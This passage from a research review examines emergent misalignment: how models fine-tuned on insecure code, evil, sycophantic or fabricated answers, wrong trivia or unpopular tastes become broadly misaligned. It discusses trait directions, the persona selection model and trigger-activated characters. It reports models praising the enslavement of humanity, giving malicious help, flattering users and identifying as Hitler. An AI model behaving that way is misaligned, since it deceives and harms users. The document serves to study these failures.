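*Agreement on the perception of moral character* gives a somewhat more unified picture, because acquaintances' ratings agreed on a general factor. The raters were 493 friends, relatives and colleagues of 173 people. Acquaintances see a person in different settings, so their agreement suggests that something carries over from one setting to another. They could also agree because they all like the person and rate them kindly, which is why the study asked raters how much they liked the person. Even so, the ratings summarise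 years of observation by people who may already believe that good qualities go together.

### Moral change as a change of identity

People also seem to think that someone's morals make them who they are. *Moral Character* describes a study by Goodwin and colleagues in which participants rated how central 80 positive traits were to a person's identity. Across the traits, centrality correlated .64 with relevance to morality and .46 with relevance to warmth.

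Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked participants to imagine that someone had changed in one respect and to judge how much of the original person was still there. The changes affected morals, other parts of personality, memories of one's life, desires, basic thinking, bodily states or perception, and some were for the better. Moral changes made someone seem less like the same person than any other kind of change did, including memory loss, although many philosophers have treated memory as the basis of personal identity. Later studies found similar results in children.

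Imagined changes may not reveal much about how people react to real ones, so in 2015 Strohminger and Nichols surveyed relatives of patients with three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often makes people dishonest, antisocial and less empathetic. Alzheimer's disease changes morals less, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control of movement, changes them least. Relatives reported the greatest change of identity in frontotemporal dementia, closely followed by Alzheimer's, and then ALS. The diseases did not differ in their reported effect on daily functioning, so impairment of daily functioning can't explain the order. Moral changes were also most strongly associated with a worse relationship with the patient, and the feeling that the patient had become someone else accounted for this link.

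The survey was observational, and the same relative described the patient's morals, identity and relationship with the family. A relative who had grown apart from the patient might therefore remember more moral decline. But the results agree with those of the experiments, in which the researchers chose the changes themselves, and together they make a good case that people tie identity to morals.

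The reason is less clear. *Moral Character* favours the functional account. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that morality may matter because it seems uniquely human, which would fit Prati and colleagues' results. According to the chapter, no known study was designed to decide between these explanations.

These findings are close to the idea that narrow training gives a model a new character, but they don't establish that other traits change along with morals. A family can feel that a father is no longer himself even if his sense of humor hasn't changed. Participants judged how much of the person remained, not whether a man who had become cruel would also start to lie.

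### Conduct and beliefs about conduct in writing

Human writing could contain a moral scale because people's conduct follows one, because writers believe it does, or both. There is stronger evidence that people believe it than that their conduct follows such a scale. People readily infer one vice from another and expect moral qualities to last. In *Once Dishonest, Always Dishonest?*, people were also more inclined to repair their reputation after criticism of their morals than of their competence, which makes sense if they expect others to share this belief. Recorded conduct is stable over time, but different kinds of conduct are only loosely related.

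Writing probably exaggerates the connection further. Bollich and colleagues' participants expressed gratitude in about 3% of their conversations and criticised someone in about 5%, and few people would write down most of these moments. Novelists and reporters choose acts that seem to reveal character, and may leave out the ones that don't fit. Comparing fiction with diaries or transcripts of ordinary talk could separate the two sources. If vices go together much more closely in fiction, the scale comes more from people's beliefs about character than from how they behave. A language model could learn the scale in either case, since it only has to predict the text.

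Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, accept that people differ in their moral traits and that these differences predict real outcomes, but doubt that anyone could accurately measure overall goodness. They raise the possibility that overall goodness resembles socioeconomic status, a summary of income, education, occupation and wealth. A pay rise improves someone's status without giving them a degree. Similarly, if moral character is a summary of separate traits, a person who starts to lie has a worse character overall but need not become crueller. Alternatively, an underlying disposition might produce honesty, compassion and fairness together, so that a change in the disposition would change them all.

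The explanation of emergent misalignment requires the model to have the second kind of scale, but real people need not have one. If writers portray characters as though a single disposition lay behind all their conduct, a model could learn that pattern even if real people don't fit it.

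## Whether language models organise traits as people do

If a language model has learned how writers portray character, it should link the same traits that readers link. Studies that directly compare language models with people have found a close match for traits in general. These studies are less informative about moral character, because most of them combine it with warmth or with good qualities in general.

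### 385 traits in people and in a model

Geng and colleagues took their human data from an online quiz about fictional characters. A volunteer who knows *Harry Potter* might rate Hermione Granger on a scale from 1 (cowardly) to 100 (brave). About 3.4 million volunteers had contributed 77.4 million ratings, covering 2,125 characters and 499 scales. Each volunteer rated only about 20 character-trait pairs, so the data are reliable only as averages, typically over 26 people. The researchers removed careless raters and unsuitable scales, such as those about age or occupation, which left 2,000 characters and 414 scales.

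Each scale now had 2,000 average ratings, one per character, and Geng and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of scales. If people rate the same characters as both cruel and vengeful, those two scales correlate strongly. The resulting table of correlations hardly depends on which volunteers did the rating, since tables from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at .998.

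The other table came from the directions in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. Of the 414 scales, 385 produced enough clear responses to give a direction, and the researchers correlated every pair of directions across their 3,584 numbers. Cosine similarity gives practically the same values. With 385 traits there are

385 × 384 / 2 = 73,920

pairs, and each pair has one value from people and one from Qwen. The two sets of values correlated at .77. The researchers also shuffled the trait labels in Qwen's table 10,000 times, and no shuffled table came close to this figure.

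Near-synonyms explain only a little of the match. Any model that captures what words mean will give "nice" and "kind" similar directions. But when Geng and colleagues left out pairs of traits that people treat as almost interchangeable, the correlation across the remaining 58,623 pairs was still .71. The match was also good for most traits individually, with a median of .80. It was best for empath–psychopath (.92) and very poor for scales that have little to do with character, such as Coke–Pepsi (.10).

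The human ratings also influenced Qwen's side of the comparison, which is a less obvious problem. For each trait, Qwen played the five characters whom the volunteers had rated highest on it, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning. If volunteers see the same villains as cruel and as vengeful, Qwen will have played some of them for both scales, and the two directions will be similar partly for that reason.

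Geng and colleagues checked this by extracting directions without any character names. For the 220 traits they could compare, the correlation was .64 without names and .78 with them, so most of the match doesn't depend on the characters. But this check is weakest for moral traits. Without a character to play, Qwen often declined to act out the harmful end of a scale, and 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales produced too few harmful responses to use. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted directions for 240 traits from instructions that encouraged or discouraged each trait. Comparing directions extracted this way with the quiz ratings would be a cleaner test.

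The directions also carry over to text that Qwen did not write. The researchers gave Qwen lines spoken by 256 characters it had not played, and measured how closely its activations matched each trait direction. The resulting personality profiles agreed moderately with the volunteers' ratings. The median correlation across all 385 traits was .33, and the correlation was positive for 95% of the characters.

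The failures suggest that the directions track how someone sounds more than what they are like. Little John, from *Robin Hood*, speaks bluntly, so his lines produced a cold and self-interested profile, although people see him as a warm companion. Because a good liar sounds honest, this limit would be a serious weakness in judging honesty.

### Where cruel, friendly and honest fall

Geng and colleagues next used principal component analysis to find the main axes of variation among the 385 directions. This method finds the line along which a set of points spreads out most, then the line at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. The first component accounted for 37% of the variance among the directions, the second for 22%, and the third for less than 10%.

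Geng and colleagues call the first component intellectual competence. It included knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and precise–vague. They call the second social warmth, and it included warm–cold, friendly–unfriendly, kind–cruel, forgiving–vengeful and joyful–miserable. They note that the two closely resemble the axes Rosenberg and his colleagues found in 1968.

Cruel and unfriendly thus fall at the same end of one axis. Geng and colleagues do not list "honest" under either component. The nearest trait they list is factual–exaggerating, which belongs to intellectual competence.

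Honesty is the trait we would most like to locate, because people take it mainly as a sign of morality. They take kindness as a sign of both morality and warmth, so we would expect to find kindness near friendliness whether or not the model has a separate moral axis. If honesty falls near factual accuracy in Qwen, then morality is split between the two main axes, with honesty on the first and kindness on the second. Moving the model towards the cold end of the second axis would then make it crueller and gloomier, but not necessarily more deceitful. Similarly, when Landy and colleagues allowed only two factors in people's ratings of acquaintances, moral traits tended to group with competence.

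The name "social warmth" may also understate how moral the second axis is. Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2021), in *Ousiometrics*, analysed ratings from the same quiz and found three main dimensions in the human data:

| Dimension | Some of its leading traits |
|---|---|
| Fool to Hero | lazy–diligent, incompetent–competent, helpless–resourceful |
| Angel to Demon | kind–cruel, forgiving–vengeful, altruistic–selfish, empath–psychopath, warm–quarrelsome |
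| Traditionalist to Adventurer | serious–playful, withdrawn–outgoing, humourless–funny |

The second of these is mostly about morality. Much of what psychologists call sociability, such as being outgoing and playful, belongs to the third. Qwen's second axis overlaps considerably with Angel to Demon, but it also includes sunny–gloomy and grumpy–cheery, which are not among the 15 leading traits of that dimension. Qwen may therefore associate kindness with cheerfulness more closely than people do. However, the two analyses are not strictly comparable, because one used ratings of characters and the other used directions.

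A separate moral direction could also exist without being a principal component. The first two components leave 41% of the variance unexplained, and it takes 21 to explain 90%. Principal component analysis finds the axes along which traits differ most, and these may not be the axes that affect the model's behaviour.

### Evaluation, potency and activity

Evaluation was the first of three dimensions that Osgood and his colleagues found in people's ratings of all kinds of concepts. The other two were potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In one study, 100 undergraduates rated 20 nouns on 50 scales such as clean–dirty and large–small. The same three dimensions appeared in many countries.

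Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, again found the dimensions of evaluation, potency and activity in a survey of 1,750 Americans. Evaluation ran from words like "fraud" and "thief" to "graceful" and "peace", potency from "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army", and activity from "chair" and "box" to "tornado" and "puppies". The general evaluation axis is hard to distinguish from a moral one, since both examples from its bad end describe crimes or criminals.

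Dodds and colleagues dispute that evaluation and potency are independent. The modern versions of these dimensions, pleasantness and dominance, correlated at .49 in ratings of more than 20,000 English words and phrases. They prefer to describe the same plane with two other axes, weak to powerful and safe to dangerous, which correspond to Fool–Hero and Angel–Demon among fictional characters. "Good" then lies halfway between "powerful" and "safe", and the scale from villainous to heroic runs in the same direction as bad to good.

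If this is right, a hero is both capable and good, and a villain is the opposite in competence as well as morals. The line from bad to good is at 45 degrees to both the competence and moral axes, so its cosine similarity with each is about .71. A model that moved towards "bad" in this general sense would lose skill and decency equally, whereas one that moved only towards Demon would keep its skill.

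Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for Osgood's dimensions in the activations of models from the Llama and Qwen families. They used 32 scales from the same survey, in which people had rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. For each word, they averaged a model's activations over four prompts, such as a request to define it. For each scale, they did the same for the words in ten pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or great and terrible, then averaged the differences within the pairs to get a direction.

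The correlation between a word's position along a direction and people's ratings ranged from .3 to more than .8, depending on the scale. Scales that correlated in the survey also had similar directions in the models. The first three components accounted for more than 45% of the variance in the 32 directions in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and more than 33% in one with 70 billion, compared with the 9.4% (3/32) expected if the directions were unrelated. The first component was evaluation in both people and models. The models' second and third components matched potency and activity less well individually, but the three components together spanned nearly the same space as in people.

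These results concern the meanings of words, not the traits of people. Kozlowski and Boutyline also dropped the trustworthy–untrustworthy scale because it was too similar to true–untrue. This was sensible for words like "piano" and "city", but it removed the scale that would have been most informative about moral character.

### How moving along one direction affects others

If two directions overlap, moving activations along one must also move them along the other. In Kozlowski and Boutyline's experiment, *w* stands for the model's activations at a word, |*w*| for their length, and *f* for a direction with a length of 1. They replaced *w* with

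*w*′ = *w* + 0.33 |*w*| *f*

which adds a push a third as long as the original activations. To see how far this moves the word along a second direction *g*, also with a length of 1, we multiply the push by the cosine similarity of the two directions:

shift along *g* = 0.33 |*w*| × cos(*f*, *g*)

The shift is 0.165 of the original length when the cosine similarity is 0.5, 0.066 when it is 0.2, and zero when the directions are at right angles. When the cosine similarity is −0.5, the word moves the same amount as at 0.5, but in the opposite direction.

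This shift follows from geometry alone, and it might not have affected the rest of the model's computation. To test whether it did, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked models which end of a scale, such as soft or hard, they associated more with a word. They then pushed the word along a different scale, such as ugly–beautiful, and recorded how the probability of each answer changed. They altered the activations only where the word appeared, so the push affected the answer indirectly, through the model's representation of the word. The answers changed more when the directions for the two scales had higher cosine similarity.

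The earlier study by Kozlowski and colleagues found the same pattern in embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers with which a model first represents each word. Many pairs of directions had cosine similarities between .1 and .3, and the largest spillovers in the smallest model changed the probability of an answer by about 10 percentage points. In their example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" makes the model more likely to associate it with "kind" than with "cruel". We would expect this from a general evaluative axis but not from a purely moral one, since beauty is not a virtue.

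Spillover was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 3-billion one. Pushing a word along a scale also had only about a tenth of the effect on the larger model's answers about that same scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is harder to steer in general and that its directions are not necessarily more independent. This probably explains most of the difference in spillover. However, the first three components also accounted for less of the variance in the larger model, so its directions may overlap somewhat less too.

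They suggest that overlapping directions could affect how good or bad behaviour generalises, and cite Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. They did not test this. Their experiment changed how a model described a word, whereas emergent misalignment changes what the model itself does.

Still, the suggestion may help explain why models that learn minor wrongdoing sometimes go on to do much worse things, which Dimakis's Oregon students would not have expected of people. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if a model's conduct changes in proportion to it, a push towards selfishness moves the model towards cruelty as much as an equal push towards cruelty moves it towards selfishness. Misalignment could then spread from minor vices to major ones.

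Studies of personality directions offer some evidence that overlaps matter. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the directions for some traits, including agreeableness and openness, overlapped. Forcing all the directions to be at right angles to each other made steering much less effective, so the shared part seems useful to the model. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the directions for "nervous" and "careless" were similar, perhaps because writers often describe anxious people as distracted or clumsy.

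*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found much less overlap. It reports that the directions for the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness, were nearly at right angles to each other. This is partly to be expected, because psychologists arrived at the Big Five by looking for traits that vary fairly independently.

In the same study, steering along the directions of greatest variance did not work, so the two main axes in Qwen may describe its trait directions without controlling its behaviour. Steering reliably changed answers when the model had to choose between options or give a rating. Its effects otherwise depended heavily on context, and explicit personality descriptions in the prompt overrode it. Kozlowski and Boutyline's models also chose between two words, so their results may overstate how much spillover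 would occur in ordinary writing.

### Whether models give morality the most weight

No published study seems to have tested whether language models weigh morality above both sociability and competence when they form overall impressions of individual people. Researchers could easily test this by giving models descriptions like those of the Ortandesi, the imaginary immigrants in Brambilla and colleagues' experiments, under a new name in case the original papers were in the models' training data. Several studies come close, but each leaves out part of the comparison.

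Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, compared five models from OpenAI and Google with 1,000 people. In each scenario, they described someone as high or low in competence, benevolence (wanting to do others good) and integrity. The models and the people then decided how far to trust a senior manager, how much to lend a business owner, how much to donate to someone starting a nonprofit, how many days to spend with a trip guide, or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The correlations between each perceived trait and trust were as follows for GPT-5 and for people:

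| Scenario | GPT-5: competence | GPT-5: benevolence | GPT-5: integrity | People: competence | People: benevolence | People: integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | .64 | .35 | .64 | .68 | .53 | .73 |
| Loan | .61 | .13 | .40 | .18 | .01 | .11 |
| Donation | .27 | .21 | .27 | .02 | −.05 | .02 |
| Trip guide | .52 | .40 | .46 | .47 | .42 | .45 |
| Babysitter | .83 | .51 | .80 | .48 | .37 | .43 |

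Integrity was the strongest predictor of trust in the manager for people and for all five models, though only barely for GPT-5. For loans, competence was the strongest predictor for people and for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which integrity was slightly stronger (.59 against .57). The relative weight of integrity and competence thus depended on the task, as it does when people hire someone or choose an expert.

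These results provide little evidence about moral primacy. Lerman and Dover did not include sociability, and trust is a narrower judgment than an overall impression. The manager scenario also used a well-known questionnaire about trust, so the models may have reproduced published findings. Lerman and Dover added the other four scenarios partly because of this risk.

They also found that people who considered someone competent tended to think the person was kind and honest too, while the models kept the three traits more separate. This is weak evidence against the claim that models have learned to link one good quality with another, because the descriptions indicated whether each trait was high or low. A careful reader would have had little reason to infer one from another. A better test would be to mention one trait and ask about the others, as Dimakis did with the Oregon students.

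The only study to include morality, sociability and ability concerned social groups. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, asked three models for 50 characteristics that most Americans associate with each of 87 groups, such as nurses, politicians and the rich. They sorted the answers into topics and measured how positively each model evaluated each group overall. For each topic, they then took whichever of three measures best predicted this evaluation: how often the topic came up, whether the group was high or low on it, or how positive the descriptions were. The correlations were:

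| Topic | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | .24 | .21 | .17 |
| Sociability | .09 | .10 | .03 |
| Ability | .12 | .22 | .15 |

Morality predicted the evaluations at least twice as well as sociability in every model, but it was clearly a better predictor than ability only in ChatGPT. All the correlations are small, with the largest corresponding to about 6% of the variance. The models are also old, and the order might differ in current ones. Still, this is the best available sign that models, like people, give more weight to honesty than to friendliness.

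The same study suggests that training a model for conversation changes its evaluations more than the topics it mentions. All three models mentioned each topic about as often as people had in earlier surveys (correlations of .94 to .96), but how positive they were about each topic matched people much less closely (.11 to .27). ChatGPT and Mixtral were more positive overall than people. The version of Llama 3 that produced the descriptions had not been trained as a chatbot, and its descriptions were about neutral on average.

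Models may also give too little weight to what people do. *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* (Tak, 2025) examines models' impressions from nearly 26,000 short descriptions of social events, such as a professor praising a student. It compares them with the predictions of affect control theory, a sociological theory based on human ratings, which gives a lot of weight to both the behaviour and the people involved. Most of the models relied mainly on who the actor was. A model that rates professors favourably whatever they do could hardly be judging them by their moral conduct. However, the study compared the models with the theory's predictions, not with new human judgments of the same events.

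### Stated impressions and internal ones

A model's stated impression of a person can differ from what its activations contain. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, had three small models write messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and lazy". They then showed each model its own messages and asked for its impression of the writer. When the question was phrased as though the writer were asking ("What is your impression of me?"), the models tended to give flattering answers and identified warm and cold writers correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing. When the question was about an unnamed third person, accuracy on warmth rose to between 62% and 81%.

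Deas and McKeown then trained probes, simple statistical classifiers that predict the author's traits from the model's activations. The probes were about 80% to 90% accurate for warmth and 75% to 85% accurate for competence, so the models' activations contained information about the author that their answers often didn't reflect. These results don't show whether the models separate morality from friendliness, because the traits counted as low in warmth included moral faults such as "double-faced" and "vicious".

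*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) compares models' and humans' ratings of described people, but social attraction is closer to liking than to an overall impression. Landy and colleagues' defence of moral primacy depends on distinguishing the two.

Models' descriptions of themselves show a similar gap. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to rate their own usual behaviour on 464 scales from the fictional-character quiz. Each scale had its own prompt, so a model could not make its answers consistent by looking back at earlier ones. The ratings from commercial models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still fitted together much as traits do in people's ratings of characters. These models described themselves as mostly heroic and angelic, and the characters they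 most resembled included the android Data from *Star Trek*.

The openly available models gave noisier and sometimes contradictory descriptions of themselves. They included Qwen 2.5-7B, whose trait directions closely matched human ratings in Geng and colleagues' study, so a model can apparently represent how traits go together without describing itself consistently. The commercial models' flattering self-descriptions are not good evidence of their character either. Prama and colleagues attribute them to the same training that shapes the models' behaviour, and note that models which describe themselves as kind can still be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear.

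## What training examples imply about the character behind them

Even if a language model represents traits much as people do, that doesn't explain why training it on insecure code would change its own behavior. One proposed explanation is that each fine-tuning example serves as evidence about the kind of person who would write it. Someone who hands over thousands of programs with hidden flaws is probably malicious, so the model starts to write like a malicious person, even on subjects other than code.

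### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe this account in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict text by many different people, real and fictional, a model has to learn to write in character. The assistant that users talk to is one of these characters, and further training shapes it. For each training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would respond that way to the request, and they predict that the assistant will become more like that character. OpenAI similarly recommends asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person might behave elsewhere.

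According to the persona selection model, pre-training gives a language model a probability distribution over personas. Each training example then raises the probability of the personas that would have given the answer in the example and lowers the probability of the others. The language model still has a distribution over personas after fine-tuning, which may be why the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only some of the time, and why the context of a question matters.

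Some of the evidence for this has little to do with good or bad character. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by stating that the United States had 38 states. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Betley's co-author Owain Evans, describes another experiment, in which Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup and composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him.

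The inference account therefore needs only a record of which traits tend to occur in the same person. That record could be a moral scale, for example, or a general evaluative scale. Researchers can test which is closer to the truth by training models on different kinds of bad examples and checking which kinds affect behavior outside the training task.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how the inference could work. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the assistant has a 98% chance of being a helpful character, a 1.5% chance of being a careless one and a 0.5% chance of being a malicious one. A user asks for code without mentioning security. The helpful character writes insecure code without saying it is insecure 1% of the time, the careless character 30% of the time and the malicious character 60% of the time.

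After *n* insecure answers, the probability of each character *c* is proportional to

*P*(*c*) × *P*(insecure | *c*)ⁿ

For a single answer, this gives .98 × .01 = .0098 for the helpful character, .015 × .3 = .0045 for the careless one and .005 × .6 = .0030 for the malicious one. Dividing each by their sum, .0173, gives the second row of the table:

| Insecure answers | Helpful | Careless | Malicious |
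|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 56.6% | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 41.6% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

After one answer, carelessness is still more likely than malice, because careless people are three times as common. But each further answer doubles the odds of malice over carelessness, since .6 is twice .3. After n answers, the odds are 2ⁿ / 3, so malice becomes more likely at the second answer and is over 300 times as likely as carelessness by the tenth.

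The result depends on the assumption that a malicious programmer writes insecure code more consistently than a careless one. This seems reasonable, because careless people often get things right by luck or habit. Every answer in Betley and colleagues' training data contained a vulnerability, and careless programmers are usually less consistent than that.

Dimakis's students in Oregon doubted that someone with minor vices would also have major ones, yet the model trained on flawed code went on to misbehave in other ways. The amount of evidence may help explain the difference. The students judged each person from three characteristics, whereas the model trained on 6,000 examples. Thousands of flawed programs in a row suggest that the programmer is a saboteur, while a single one would suggest only carelessness.

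What an example implies about the character depends as much on the request as on the answer. Suppose the user asks for insecure code to show to a class, and all three characters would provide it 95% of the time. Each example then multiplies all three probabilities by 0.95, so after we divide by their sum they are still 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%, however many examples there are. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which encourages the child to act rather than to bully.

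### Where training departs from the example

Taken literally, the calculation makes some wrong predictions. It would make the malicious character practically certain after 6,000 examples, but only 6% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to the pre-registered questions were misaligned.

The example also leaves out a fourth character, who always writes insecure code but is helpful in every other way. Suppose this character has a prior probability of only 1 in 10,000. The malicious character writes insecure code with a probability of .6, so after eight insecure answers the fourth character would be more likely than the malicious one. After 6,000 examples, a perfect Bayesian would conclude that the assistant had one odd habit. This could be part of why most answers stay ordinary, but it makes the remaining misalignment harder to explain.

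It also suggests that misalignment should appear early in training and then fade as the narrow explanation becomes the most probable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Models mastered the training task before they became misaligned, and stopping early usually prevented the misalignment while keeping more than 90% of the performance on the task. This fits the original three characters better, since the helpful one becomes improbable almost at once, while the malicious one keeps becoming more probable relative to the careless one. But the misalignment was consistent in only 2 of the 12 open models in that study, so many models may never make the inference.

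Reversing the effect takes far fewer examples than Bayes' rule implies. When OpenAI took the GPT-4o it had trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code, 120 examples brought its misalignment down to 0%. With the invented numbers, each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice over helpfulness by 60, while each secure answer divides them by only .99 / .4, or about 2.5, so cancelling 6,000 insecure answers would take about 27,000 secure ones. Training evidently doesn't weight all the evidence equally, and recent examples seem to count for much more.

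One prediction that holds up is that, with enough evidence, the starting probabilities should hardly matter. If malice were ten times rarer at the start, it would overtake carelessness only three or four answers later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pre-training data portrayed AI differently, including one trained on extra examples of well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. This is a weak test because many other accounts would predict the same result.

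The Bayesian example is therefore best treated as a guide to which data should cause misalignment, not as a description of how training works. Marks and colleagues claim only that training can be viewed in Bayesian terms.

### When the user asks for insecure code

Betley and colleagues included control datasets to find out what in the training data caused emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one that contained secure code and another that contained insecure code the user wanted for educational purposes. Neither made the model broadly misaligned.

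*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds that the models trained on the educational data still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original data. But this behavior did not generalize to broader misalignment. Training on flawed code is therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, and what the code implies about the programmer's intentions seems to matter.

This comparison favours the moral axis over a general evaluative one. The code is equally bad in both datasets, so if poor workmanship moved a model towards "bad" in general, both should have caused misalignment. However, the educational answers could still count as good on the evaluative axis, because they give users what they want. To rule this out, researchers would need to train a model on answers that are disappointing but plainly well meant, such as flawed code from an assistant that apologises for its lack of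 skill.

When *Inoculation Prompting* prompted the educational models with "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", a small fraction of their answers were misaligned. This should not have happened if the educational request had removed all evidence of malice. The request seems to have limited where the misalignment appears without fully preventing it.

*Conditional misalignment* found something similar after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful answers. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard conditions, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When its instructions resembled the coding examples, GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers the more insecure code it had trained on. The inference account can explain this, since someone malicious only in coding contexts could have written both the insecure code and the helpful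 answers, while someone malicious in all situations would not have written the helpful answers. But then the model has acquired something closer to the "local" traits that philosophers sceptical of character accept than to a position on a single moral scale.

### Malicious advice and mistaken advice

Insecure code could come from malice or incompetence. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They took user questions about health, careers and car maintenance from OpenAI's research. GPT-5 wrote 6,000 answers in each subject as each of three characters: an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, and a hallucinating one that confidently makes things up. The researchers fine-tuned two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on these answers, and trained others on OpenAI's incorrect advice for comparison.

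The evil answers were blatant. For example, when a user asked about ankle discomfort after cold showers, the assistant correctly suggested poor circulation as a possible cause, imagined with delight how the problem might get worse, and advised the user to ignore it.

Training on the evil answers produced much more misalignment than training on incorrect advice, which produced almost none. The evil answers barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while the incorrect advice lowered them. Su and colleagues conclude that misalignment comes from a change of character, not from corrupted knowledge.

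This favours the moral axis over a general evaluative one, which would predict a loss of skill as well as decency. But the training data partly explain the result. The evil assistant in the examples is knowledgeable about medicine, so the models were learning to imitate a competent villain, and nothing in the examples rewarded getting facts wrong. The spread from open cruelty about health to open cruelty about cars is also less surprising than the spread from insecure code to praise for enslaving humanity.

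Across subjects, the sycophantic and hallucinating characters came through more strongly than the evil one. In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues trained models to take on a character only when a trigger, such as an unusual word, appeared in the prompt. The trigger brought out the intended trait while the other two stayed low. Cruelty, flattery and fabrication are all bad, so a model moving along a general evaluative axis should have shown more of all three. Fabrication is also a failure of honesty, so the result is hard to explain with a single moral axis as well.

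Training on these milder faults also produced some seriously harmful behavior. Su and colleagues wrote prompts to suit each character and measured how often those prompts led models to give usable help with malicious requests. The original models did so at most 1% of the time. After training, the two evil models did so 76% and 81% of the time, the hallucinating ones 72% and 81%, and the sycophantic ones 56% and 45%. But a model that has learned to flatter or make things up may simply have stopped refusing requests, which requires no ill will.

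### Wrong answers

Su and colleagues found near-zero misalignment from training on incorrect advice, which conflicts with OpenAI's results for GPT-4o. That model became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers but not on correct ones. OpenAI found the same with reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards some of a model's answers. The reasoning model o3-mini became misaligned when rewarded for incorrect information or vulnerable code, and it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

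The difference may be due to the models. Su and colleagues used much smaller ones, and their scoring counted only clear malice or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. But small open models can become misaligned too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets. The models gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions 18% of the time on average after training on incorrect financial advice, and almost never after training on insecure code.

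Training on wrong answers about harmless subjects can also make models much more harmful. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and, separately, on the 6,000 insecure programs. They asked the models provocative questions and scored the most harmful of ten answers to each from 0 to 1. The original models averaged .07, the models trained on insecure code .39, and the models trained on wrong trivia answers .71.

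This supports the evaluative axis less than it first seems to. A wrong answer about a capital city harms nobody, but consistently wrong answers can still be evidence of bad moral character. People who don't know the answers to trivia questions still get some right, so a person who is wrong 800 times in a row probably knows the answers and is lying or mocking the questioner. In the Bayesian example, consistent error favours malice over ignorance, just as consistent vulnerabilities favour sabotage over carelessness.

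The results on wrong answers therefore favour neither axis. Researchers could test which one matters by training on two sets of errors, one that the original model would classify as wrong and another on subjects where it lacks the information to do so. If broad misalignment depends on dishonesty, only the first set should cause it, but if being wrong is enough, both sets should.

### Unpopular tastes

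A dataset about taste avoids the problem of hidden dishonesty. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to answer questions about music, architecture and similar subjects with unpopular preferences. In a sample from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the user asks what music the assistant likes, and it says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. The answers harm nobody and give users what they asked for.

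The fine-tuned model still gave misaligned answers to the original research's questions 15.9% of the time. Training on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, caused notably less misalignment. The effect also appeared when the training answers expressed unpopular tastes mildly and explained them at length. Woodruff replicated the results with an open model, Qwen2.5-32B.

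The link also works in the other direction. Woodruff had the idea for the dataset after noticing that models trained on medical disinformation, lies or cheating on tasks tended to prefer art and music that most people dislike. We would expect this change in taste from a general evaluative axis but not from a moral one, because unpopular taste is not immoral. Of the results on training data, Woodruff's two findings favour the evaluative axis most clearly.

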